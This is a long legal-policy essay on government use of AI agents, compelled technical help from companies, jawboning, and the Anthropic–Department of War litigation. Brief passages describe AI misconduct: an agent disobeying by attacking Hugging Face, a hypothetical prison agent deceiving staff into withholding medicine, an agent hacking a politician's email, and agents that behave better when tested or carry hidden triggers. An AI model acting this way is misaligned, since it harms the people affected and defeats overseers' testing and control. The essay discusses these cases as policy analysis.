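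The supporting doctrine, the unitary executive theory, holds that the president must control everyone who exercises executive power. *Slaughter* strengthened it, but Point of Order notes that the power to dismiss officers only partly settles whether a president may direct their decisions. Rosenblum and Hills (2026), in *Presidential Administration After Arthrex*, argue that the law can sometimes limit the president to supervision. Statutes also often assign a decision to a named official, who must give the true reasons for it. An official could not, for example, justify a rule about wetlands by saying that a model predicted the president would approve.

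Such a model raises a further difficulty for the theory, which gives power to the president, not to a prediction of what the president thinks. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, expects in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026) that the greater change will come from a model in the Oval Office that gathers information from every agency and advises the president directly. DiNapoli notes that, in the Justice Department's view, the president cannot delegate some decisions, such as whether to approve a bill. A president who always followed the model's advice would test that rule, but it is hard to see who could prove in court that the president had done so.

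### Enforcing every visa overstay

Rozenshtein's example of complete enforcement is a system that finds everyone who overstays a visa and starts a case against each one. In the 2023 fiscal year the Department of Homeland Security counted about 565,000 overstays among 39 million expected departures. Software that correctly classified 99 per cent of the visitors in each group, those who overstayed and those who did not, would catch about 559,000 overstayers but also wrongly flag about 384,000 people who had left on time or had permission to stay. At 99.9 per cent accuracy it would still wrongly flag about 38,000.

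| Stage | Officials today | What agents could change | Where a court could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Match travel records and review selected leads | Add other databases and review every lead | If gathering the data was an unlawful search |
| Choosing cases | Set priorities because staff are scarce | Pursue everyone | Rarely, since people here unlawfully generally cannot claim selective enforcement |
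| Starting a case | An authorised officer issues a notice | Draft every notice for officers to sign in bulk | An immigration judge can dismiss a defective notice |
| Hearing | A government lawyer must prove the overstay | File cases faster than judges can hear them | Immigration judge, appeals board, then a federal appeals court |
| Deportation | Officers find, detain and remove the person | Locate people and plan transport | A federal judge can order release from unlawful detention |

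Hearings would be the main bottleneck. More than three million cases were already waiting at the end of 2025, and most people admitted on a visa are entitled to a hearing before deportation. But if someone misses their hearing, a judge can order them deported as long as the government properly sent notice to the last address they gave. An agent could prepare half a million notices in a day. Many would go to old addresses, and people could be ordered deported without knowing they had a case, much as people in Michigan lost fraud cases they didn't know about.

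Challenging the whole system would be difficult because Congress has barred lower courts from issuing class-wide injunctions against the main detention and deportation laws. Most people would have to fight their cases individually. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, so the administration also controls much of the first review.

Complete enforcement would also make the law harsher in practice. Someone who overstays by more than 180 days and then leaves generally cannot return for three years, or for ten years if the overstay lasted a year or more. Congress set these penalties knowing that officials would never catch everyone, but courts would apply them as written even if officials did. Supporters of complete enforcement could fairly reply that the present system punishes only those unlucky enough to be caught, and that Congress should soften the law if it does not want the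 government to enforce it.

### Risks of replacing officials

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) are more concerned with what the government would lose if AI agents replaced its staff. Officials have reasons to refuse an illegal order, including their consciences and the chance that a later administration will prosecute them. Developers will probably design agents to obey unless the law requires otherwise. They do not always succeed, as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face showed, but this is not a safeguard, because an agent that sometimes disobeys is not especially likely to disobey illegal orders.

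Agents would also expose fewer scandals. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people spoke up. An agent designed to protect secrets will not go to the press, which gives officials a reason to use it for their most controversial work. Its logs could hold more evidence than any one witness could give, but the public would see that evidence only if someone with access to the logs were willing to disclose it.

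The speed of AI agents also means that they can do harm before a court can stop them. If an agency wrongly cancels 100,000 people's benefits overnight, an injunction a week later comes too late for those whose rent was due that week. Suing the federal government for money afterwards is hard because sovereign immunity blocks many claims.

The paper also warns that officials could hide who was responsible for an AI agent's actions. An agent might break into a rival politician's email without revealing that it worked for the government. The politician would then struggle to establish standing to sue the government. Requiring the government's AI agents to carry a digital identity would help in ordinary dealings, but officials planning a crime would leave it off.

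### The case for using AI anyway

Bureaucratic resistance also blocks lawful policies that people voted for. In 1952 Truman predicted that Eisenhower would give orders from the Oval Office and "nothing will happen". An official who quietly ignores a lawful policy is not protecting anyone's rights. Voters can also judge a president more fairly if agencies do what the president asks. Rozenshtein himself thinks the government should use AI, because it could provide faster service and reduce bias.

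FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that software helped the Department of Veterans Affairs cut the average time for a benefits claim from 141 days to 81. The department got 94 per cent of individual issues right but only 83 per cent of whole claims, so roughly one decision in six contained a mistake. The two rates are consistent if a typical claim raises three issues, because 0.94³ is about 0.83. Without comparable figures from before the software was introduced, it is impossible to say whether accuracy improved.

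Human decisions are often flawed too. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, cites research suggesting that algorithms could improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, and argues that algorithms' errors are often easier to find and correct. An agency can fix every future decision by correcting one system, whereas retraining thousands of officials takes years. But because one system makes all the decisions, one improper instruction can also affect them all at once.

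### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that do what their users ask but refuse to break a core set of laws, including the Constitution and serious criminal statutes. The aim is to keep the benefits of agents while restoring the possibility of refusal. Because current law imposes duties only on people and organisations, the paper proposes making agents "legal actors" that have duties without rights.

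Suppose the White House tells an AI agent at the IRS to audit 50 named donors to the other party. A federal statute makes it a crime for the president or White House staff to request an audit of a particular taxpayer, and IRS employees who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general. A law-following agent would refuse, explain why and keep a record, but Congress would have to extend the employees' reporting duty to software. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, warn that an agent without such limits could target opponents without leaving evidence of a decision to do so.

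Lawsuits after the fact may not be enough. In an example from *Law-Following AI*, an AI agent running a state prison deceives the staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner might have nobody to sue, because Section 1983 allows suits only against a "person", the staff did not know about the deception, and the state may be immune. If a company ran the agent, the prisoner could probably sue the company, since *West v. Atkins* treats contractors who take over prisoners' medical care as acting for the state, but damages would not restore the prisoner's sight.

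Congress could require law-following agents through its control of spending. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would let agencies spend money on agents for surveillance, prosecution and similar work only after the agents passed a specified test. The condition should cover spending to operate agents as well as to buy them, because an agency could otherwise download an open-weight model and train it not to refuse. Agencies would also need to repeat the test after each update.

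Agencies are not yet ready to test well whether AI agents obey the law. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that some officials said they had trouble finding technical experts to evaluate suppliers' proposals. Testing an agent is harder than judging a proposal, because the agent may behave better when it detects a test or contain a hidden trigger that switches off its limits.

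### Who decides what the law requires

An agent can easily refuse an unlawful order when the law is clear. When it is unclear, the agent could rely on its own reading, but *Law-Following AI* warns that this might lead to radically unorthodox conclusions. The agent could instead predict what a court would decide. But many questions about executive power never reach a court, and judges disagree. For years the surveillance court accepted the government's view that nearly all Americans' phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. A federal appeals court rejected that view in 2015, so an agent's answer would have depended on which judges it was trained to predict.

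Critics can object that AI agents that refuse orders would be overruling elected officials and their appointees. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and a statute that required AI agents to disregard them might be unconstitutional. The objection is weaker if officials can still carry out the order themselves. The president then needs, as earlier presidents did, a person willing to do the job and answer for it. But if an agency has dismissed most of its staff, nobody may be left to do it, and the agent's refusal comes close to a veto.

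Letting a developer choose the legal interpretation is also troubling. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether an agent should follow a statute's literal text or its purpose. Through training, a company could settle that question for thousands of agency decisions, and it could present its own policy preferences as law. Congress could limit this power by publishing the list of laws and the test, and by requiring refusal only for clear violations. The agent would send doubtful questions to a named official and record the answer. This version would stop the audit of the 50 donors but probably not the collection of phone records, which a court had approved. That limitation seems acceptable in exchange for keeping developers out of disputed legal questions.

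Judges would still have to settle disputes over the agents' rules, and one trial judge's ruling might change how every agent in the government behaves. *Law-Following AI* suggests giving such cases to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from across the country.

### What Congress and the courts could use

Rozenshtein suggests that Congress approve the most capable systems before agencies deploy them, end emergencies after 30 or 60 days unless it renews them, and create an inspector general for AI. A president could veto any of these measures. A president could also dismiss the inspector general, as happened to about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. The GAO is a safer choice because the president nominates its head but cannot dismiss them. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress cannot give the head of the GAO executive power, so the GAO could inspect AI agents and publish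 its findings but could not order an agency to switch an agent off.

In 2022, Congress wrote into statute the requirement that agencies list their uses of AI, but it left out national security uses, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. A classified list for the intelligence and armed services committees would fill part of that gap. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* raises more ambitious possibilities, such as agents that report wrongdoing to Congress or automatically obey subpoenas and court orders. Automatic reports could overwhelm committees with false alarms, and presidents would claim privilege over some of the information. Having agents automatically obey court orders is easier to defend, since officials already have to obey them.

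Judges would need technical experts and reliable records. DiNapoli proposes that Congress fund a presidential model only if its prompts, outputs and logs are preserved, and Congress could apply the same condition to every agency's agents. This is probably the easiest reform to pass, because Congress can attach it to a spending bill the president needs, and it does not limit what the president can decide. A court could then see whether an agency had instructed its agent to target the president's opponents. The people affected would still need some reason to suspect this before they sued, so Congress should give the GAO access to the logs even when no one has sued.

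## Orders and informal pressure on technology companies

When a government wants something that only a technology company can provide, it can buy it, order the company to supply it, or press for it informally. An order needs a legal basis, which the company can usually challenge in court. Informal pressure often leaves much less for a judge to examine.

### Seizing the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills a few hours before a national strike was due to begin. He thought a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

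In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled for the companies, six to three, less than eight weeks after the order. Justice Black wrote that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. The government called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize businesses to stop strikes, and had refused.

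Only Justices Black and Douglas insisted that a president always needs specific authority for a seizure, according to the encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer*. Judges now mostly follow Justice Jackson's concurrence, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has rejected it. A president who seized a developer's data centres without statutory authority would probably lose in court, so disputes over modern orders are mostly about how far existing statutes go.

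### Help with a search

Police sometimes need a company's help to carry out a search that a judge has approved. In 1976 FBI agents investigating illegal gambling in New York had permission to record the numbers dialled from two telephones. To attach their equipment without being noticed, they needed spare lines from the New York Telephone Company, which refused to provide them.

In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold an order requiring the phone company to help the FBI install pen registers, which record the numbers dialed from a phone. It relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other work. The Court noted that the suspects were using the company's lines, that the FBI had no other practical way to carry out the surveillance, that the company regularly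 used such devices itself, and that the FBI would pay for the help. The majority warned that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens on companies under the Act.

Digital networks later made wiretaps harder, and Congress responded with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994. It requires telephone companies to build networks that can isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to the police under a court order. Agencies may not dictate how the networks are designed, and a company need not decrypt messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key. The FCC extended the duty to broadband providers and many internet calling services in 2005, but the act exempts information services, which almost certainly include chatbots.

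A built-in capability can also help criminals and spies. In 2024 hackers linked to China reportedly broke into systems that American phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

### The locked iPhone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI had a warrant for the husband's work iPhone. Apple handed over the phone's online backups, but the latest was six weeks old. The phone was locked and might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes.

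In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would:

- stop the phone from erasing its data;
- remove the delays between wrong guesses;
- let the FBI enter guesses from a computer.

iPhones accept only software that Apple has digitally signed, so the FBI could not simply write its own. With Apple's version, each guess would take about 80 milliseconds. A computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes, and all million six-digit ones in about 22 hours.

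The government relied on the All Writs Act and *New York Telephone*. It argued that Apple was closely connected to the search because it had designed the phone's software and still controlled it. Apple replied that the telephone company had only lent equipment it already had, whereas complying with this order would take six to ten engineers up to four weeks. It also argued that Congress had decided in 1994 which companies must build in access for the police, and had left out companies like Apple. Finally, Apple argued that code is speech, so the government could not force the company to write it.

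Before the California judge could hear these arguments, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, rejected a similar request about a drug dealer's iPhone. He concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". That phone ran older software, and Apple could extract its data without writing new software. If the All Writs Act did not cover that request, it could hardly cover the more demanding one in California, although a magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

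The day before the California hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it a way into the phone. A week later it had the data and withdrew its demand for Apple's help. In April somebody gave investigators the passcode in the Brooklyn case, and the government dropped its challenge to Orenstein's ruling. No appeals court decided whether the All Writs Act can make a company write software. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that an FBI technical unit had begun asking outside firms for help only shortly before the government went to court, which weakens the claim that only Apple could help.

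The same distinction would matter for an AI developer. An order to run an existing search tool on one suspect's account would resemble *New York Telephone*, while an order to train a chatbot to coax a confession from that suspect would be much closer to what the FBI asked of Apple.

### Britain's secret order

British law gives the government a power that the FBI lacked. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a communications company a "technical capability notice". *How the Government Lost Control of Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that a notice requires the company to develop and maintain the ability to help with later warrants, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The required ability can include removing encryption that the company applied. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal,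 but it may not reveal the notice without permission.

In early 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice that reportedly concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts online backups so that only the user's own devices hold the keys. The notice reportedly applied worldwide, though Computer Weekly found that it covered targeted access and not bulk surveillance. Apple stopped offering the setting to British users that February. Martin (2026) writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that this appears to be how Apple complied.

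American officials objected, and in August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had dropped its demand. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office issued a second notice the next month, limited to British users (*Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case because of a "change of circumstances", and Apple began another in July 2026, according to the tribunal's judges (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Two campaign groups and two individuals have a separate claim.

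On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The government had argued that even confirming this would damage national security, and that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" it. But newspapers had reported the notice, citing government sources. The judges inferred that the government had authorised those briefings, so confirmation would tell its adversaries little, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The government said it had investigated one of the reports and found no source, but Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the government gave no details of the investigation.

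The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. It expects to hold the trial in the first half of 2027, partly in secret. Apple disputes that the act lets the government regulate the security features a company offers, and argues that the notice interferes with privacy more than necessary. Meanwhile, new users in Britain cannot turn the setting on, and existing users will eventually have to turn it off.

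A government spokesperson said that elected governments and judges should make such decisions, not "the boardrooms of technology companies". That is a reasonable argument for letting police read a suspect's files with a warrant. It is a less convincing argument for a change that weakens the security of people not named in any warrant, especially when the government tried to hide the order from voters.

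### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the American government its broadest power over private production. The act's compulsory powers matter more for AI than the power it gives the president to finance industry, which the Energy Department used in October 2026 to put $42 million towards a gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

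A priority order under the Defense Production Act puts the government ahead of a company's other customers. Agencies issue these orders regularly, including for software. The broader allocation power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary for national defence. The government used it during the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminium. The president can also require companies to accept contracts. The act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used that power in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, under an order since rescinded.

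*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examines how far the Act's powers reach, after the Secretary of War threatened to use them against the company. Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic's technical staff, according to LawAI's *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein*, though his analysis favours the government on one important point.

| Demand on a developer | Power | Government's position |
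|---|---|---|
| Report on training and safety tests | Information | Fairly strong |
| Serve the military first | Priority orders | Strong for a product already on sale |
| Supply the model without its usage policy | Priority or allocation | Disputed |
| Retrain the model to remove its refusals | Compelled contracts or allocation | Weak |

The disputed cases depend partly on whether the government can order a product that a company does not make. Some federal agencies think it can. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted this, and the major questions doctrine supports him. The regulations also let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". But the Commerce Department can override that protection, so it may not help much against a determined administration.

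The government can argue that a model without its usage policy is the same product, with the same weights, under different contract terms, while the developer can argue that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's wording about conditions arguably favours the government. The act's original use also supports that reading, since nobody would have called steel for bombs a different product from steel for bridges.

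A developer that hosts its model has a stronger argument than a steel mill does. The mill's work ends at delivery, but the developer keeps running the model and would have to carry out each task it had refused to allow. The argument is weaker if the customer runs the model on its own systems, or if the developer has already sold the model to someone else without the restrictions.

Winning this argument might also get the government less than it wanted, because a model can still refuse a task after the developer removes its usage policy. Stopping those refusals would require retraining the model, which looks much more like ordering a new product. The government would have some basis for demanding this, since the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, and it would have a stronger statute than the FBI had against Apple. But a court might doubt that Congress meant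 to let the president redesign a product against its maker's wishes, and the developer could argue that its training choices are protected speech.

Accounts differ on whether the threat concerned contract terms or the model's training. Rozenshtein thought the government most likely wanted to remove the contractual restrictions, while Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for a law firm, describe an attempt to make the company redesign its model's safety features. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026) relayed Rozenshtein's analysis and asked readers for credible opposing views.

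Congress must renew the act periodically and could settle the matter when it does. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would extend the act beyond September 2026, while neighbouring programmes in the draft run only to December 11. Senators Warren and Kim warned that using the act against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

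A company that received a formal order would probably comply under protest, since refusal can be a crime, and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. But officials may not need to issue one. Baker observes that the possibility of an order may be enough to make a company agree.

### Persuasion and coercion

Lawyers use the term "jawboning" when officials informally pressure a company to do what the government could not lawfully order. In the 1950s Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission sent a distributor lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution and that the police had copies of its lists. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the listed books, and the distributor stopped selling them.

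In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held, eight to one, that a Rhode Island commission had violated the First Amendment by sending a distributor notices that listed books it found objectionable. The commission could not ban anything and told the courts that it was only giving advice, but the Court reasoned that people do not lightly ignore officials' thinly veiled threats of prosecution. The publishers could sue even though the notices went to their distributor, because the notices named their books and had plainly led the distributor to stop selling them.

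Officials may still criticise a company and try to change its mind. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges look at the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The Supreme Court endorsed these factors in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). A health official who calls a chatbot's advice on dieting disgraceful is persuading its developer. A regulator who says the same and adds that a pending investigation will go better if the developer changes the advice is probably coercing it.

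The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged something similar about Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services. After a school shooting in 2018, Vullo allegedly told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's claim proceed. In July 2025, an appeals court held that Vullo could not be held liable for damages, because earlier cases had not clearly established that her alleged conduct was unlawful. Future officials will find that defence harder to use. New York has since put its new office for frontier AI in the same department.

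### Why the *Murthy* plaintiffs could not sue

During the pandemic, White House and health officials repeatedly, and sometimes angrily, urged social media companies to remove posts the officials considered false. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, and lower courts restricted such contacts. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court reversed, six to three, because none of the plaintiffs had standing.

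Each plaintiff had to show that a particular official had probably caused a platform to restrict that plaintiff's posts. The platforms had their own reasons to remove false health claims, and had begun doing so before some of their contacts with officials. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show a substantial risk that officials would cause such restrictions again. DiResta (2026) notes in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* that even the strongest plaintiff, Jill Hines, barely linked some past restrictions to officials and could not show that risk. The majority also found that the trial judge had made serious factual errors. Justice Alito argued in dissent that Hines had shown enough, and that the pressure was subtler than in *Vullo* but no less coercive.

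The Court never decided whether the officials had broken the law. After the presidency changed hands, the Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. The consent decree bars the Surgeon General and two agencies, for ten years, from threatening five named platforms to make them suppress the plaintiffs' speech. It does not bind the White House, protect other users or cover AI developers.

The next month, the State Department accepted broader limits in a case brought by the Daily Wire, a conservative news site. Until 2036, the department may not fund or promote tools meant to suppress or fact-check Americans' speech. The Justice Department (2026) also settled *Berenson v. Biden*, another case about pressure on social media companies.

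DiResta argues that these settlements prove nothing about what the Biden administration did, because the government's new leaders agreed with the people suing it. She has a stake in the dispute, since Hines sued her in a related case, but she is right that no court made such a finding. By its own terms, the *Murthy* decree is not evidence of wrongdoing.

Officials who publicly announce their demands make it easier to prove that government pressure led a company to act, while quiet demands leave much less evidence. In October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that her department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, and that Apple had done so. The app's developer sued that December and could cite Bondi's own words.

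Quiet pressure on an AI developer would be particularly hard to challenge. Suppose an official asks a developer to make its chatbot less willing to discuss a strike, and the next version gives vaguer answers. Users would probably not notice, and if they did, the developer could say it had changed the training for its own reasons. The developer could sue, but it might not want to if it is waiting for an export licence or a federal contract.

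The steel companies could show a judge Truman's written order, but a company pressured informally may have no such document. Congress could create some record by requiring officials to log any request that a company restrict lawful speech or change how its model answers, and to publish the log after a delay. The rule could make exceptions for active investigations, and officials could still warn a company about foreign hackers or a dangerous flaw. Some officials would avoid the log by calling from a private number, but anyone who later proved the call would also have evidence that the official had tried to hide it.

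## Suppliers that restrict government use: Anthropic and the Department of War

A company that sells technology to a government can attach conditions to the sale, and a government that dislikes those conditions can usually buy elsewhere. Disputes are harder to resolve when the government already depends on the product, or when it wants to punish the company for refusing. Both problems arose in 2026 between Anthropic and the Department of War.

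### Earlier refusals

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's software helped the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The Pentagon did not blacklist Google, and other companies took over the work.

Ukraine had fewer options in September 2022, when it planned to attack Russian ships near occupied Crimea with naval drones. The drones needed Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk refused to extend coverage to the area. No other company offered a comparable service. The next year, the Pentagon signed its own Starlink contract for Ukraine, which reportedly gave the Pentagon more control over where the service worked.

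In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and the company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere.

### From a contract to a blacklist

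The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Anthropic dispute, and most of its facts are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

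That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Amodei also argued that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

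In January 2026 an Anthropic executive asked a defence contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted press articles identifying the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, the morality of the operation or Claude's performance. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

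Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from government systems and contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

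The government then acted in three steps:

1. On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies such as the Department of War had six months to phase it out.
2. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted an order to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".
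3. On March 4 Anthropic received formal notices, dated the day before, that designated it under two different statutes.

On March 2, Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment behind the designation. On March 4, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Congress passed the first statute, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Differences between the two statutes' similar definitions decided much of the litigation.

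| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function |
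| What it protects | Sensitive national security systems | Information technology that agencies and their contractors use |
| Procedure | Consult officials, consider milder measures, explain the decision to Congress | Consider milder measures and hear the supplier first, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

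Suppose a company sells the army a translation program and openly says that the program will not translate interrogations. Under § 3252, the government would need some reason to think the company was an adversary that might subvert army systems. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713, the company's deliberate control over what the program will do may be enough.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the department had used both statutes. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of military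 technology during an active conflict.

### What Judge Lin decided

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one claim, though some or all of the claims failed against a few agencies because they had taken no final action or no action at all.

**Retaliation.** First Amendment retaliation means the government punishing a person or company for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

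Lin found direct evidence of motive in the government's statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk increased when the company engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it acted because Anthropic refused to change the contract, and that it would not have kept negotiating if speech had been the problem. Lin thought the negotiations suggested the opposite, because officials were willing to bargain in private while they punished Anthropic for making its case publicly.

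The government's best evidence is the February 24 ultimatum, in which Hegseth tied the designation to the contract terms two days before Amodei publicly refused them. This suggests that refusing the terms might have been enough to trigger the designation. But Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview about the same limits, and newspapers were covering the dispute. The contract disagreement also does not explain why a company that sold boots to the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

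The government argued for the more lenient free-speech test that applies when it acts as an employer or customer. In *Pickering* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher for criticising its spending in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher but said that judges must weigh an employee's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running an effective service. In *Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended this test to contractors. A Kansas rubbish hauler had alleged that his county ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners.

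Lin held that the *Pickering* balance did not apply because the government had gone far beyond managing its own contracts. It had barred Anthropic from all federal work, told private companies not to deal with it, and made a public example of it. The government's lawyer conceded that *Pickering* covers only keeping or ending contractual relationships. Lin added that Anthropic would win even under *Pickering*, because measures this broad were not a reasonable response to a hypothetical risk. If the department had only let its contract expire, *Pickering* would have applied and the government would have had a much stronger case.

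**Due process.** The government generally owes a company notice and a hearing if it both damages the company's reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Lin applied the *Mathews* balancing test and found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand. She relied partly on *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier, in which the D.C. Circuit held that the Department of War should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, before labelling it a Chinese military company.

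A hearing might have corrected a factual mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it has no such access. Each new version is a separate model, and the department tests it before installing it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. That is possible, since testing cannot cover every situation, but it is equally true of other developers. The department decides when to install a new version, so it had time to hear Anthropic first.

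**Administrative law.** Federal agencies must stay within their statutory powers, follow required procedures and give genuine reasons for their decisions. Lin found that Hegseth had failed on all three counts:

- The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth stop military contractors from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
- Section 3252 covers covert sabotage by adversaries, and an open disagreement about contract terms is not sabotage.
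- Hegseth sent identical letters to six congressional committees without discussing milder measures, as the statute required.
- The department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who handled research and engineering, wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic.
- Officials wrote nearly all of the supporting documents after Hegseth had announced the result, which suggested to Lin that the stated reason was a pretext.

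She also held that nine agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of War, had acted without legal authority when they cut off Anthropic. Five others, including NASA, won on that claim because they had taken only interim steps.

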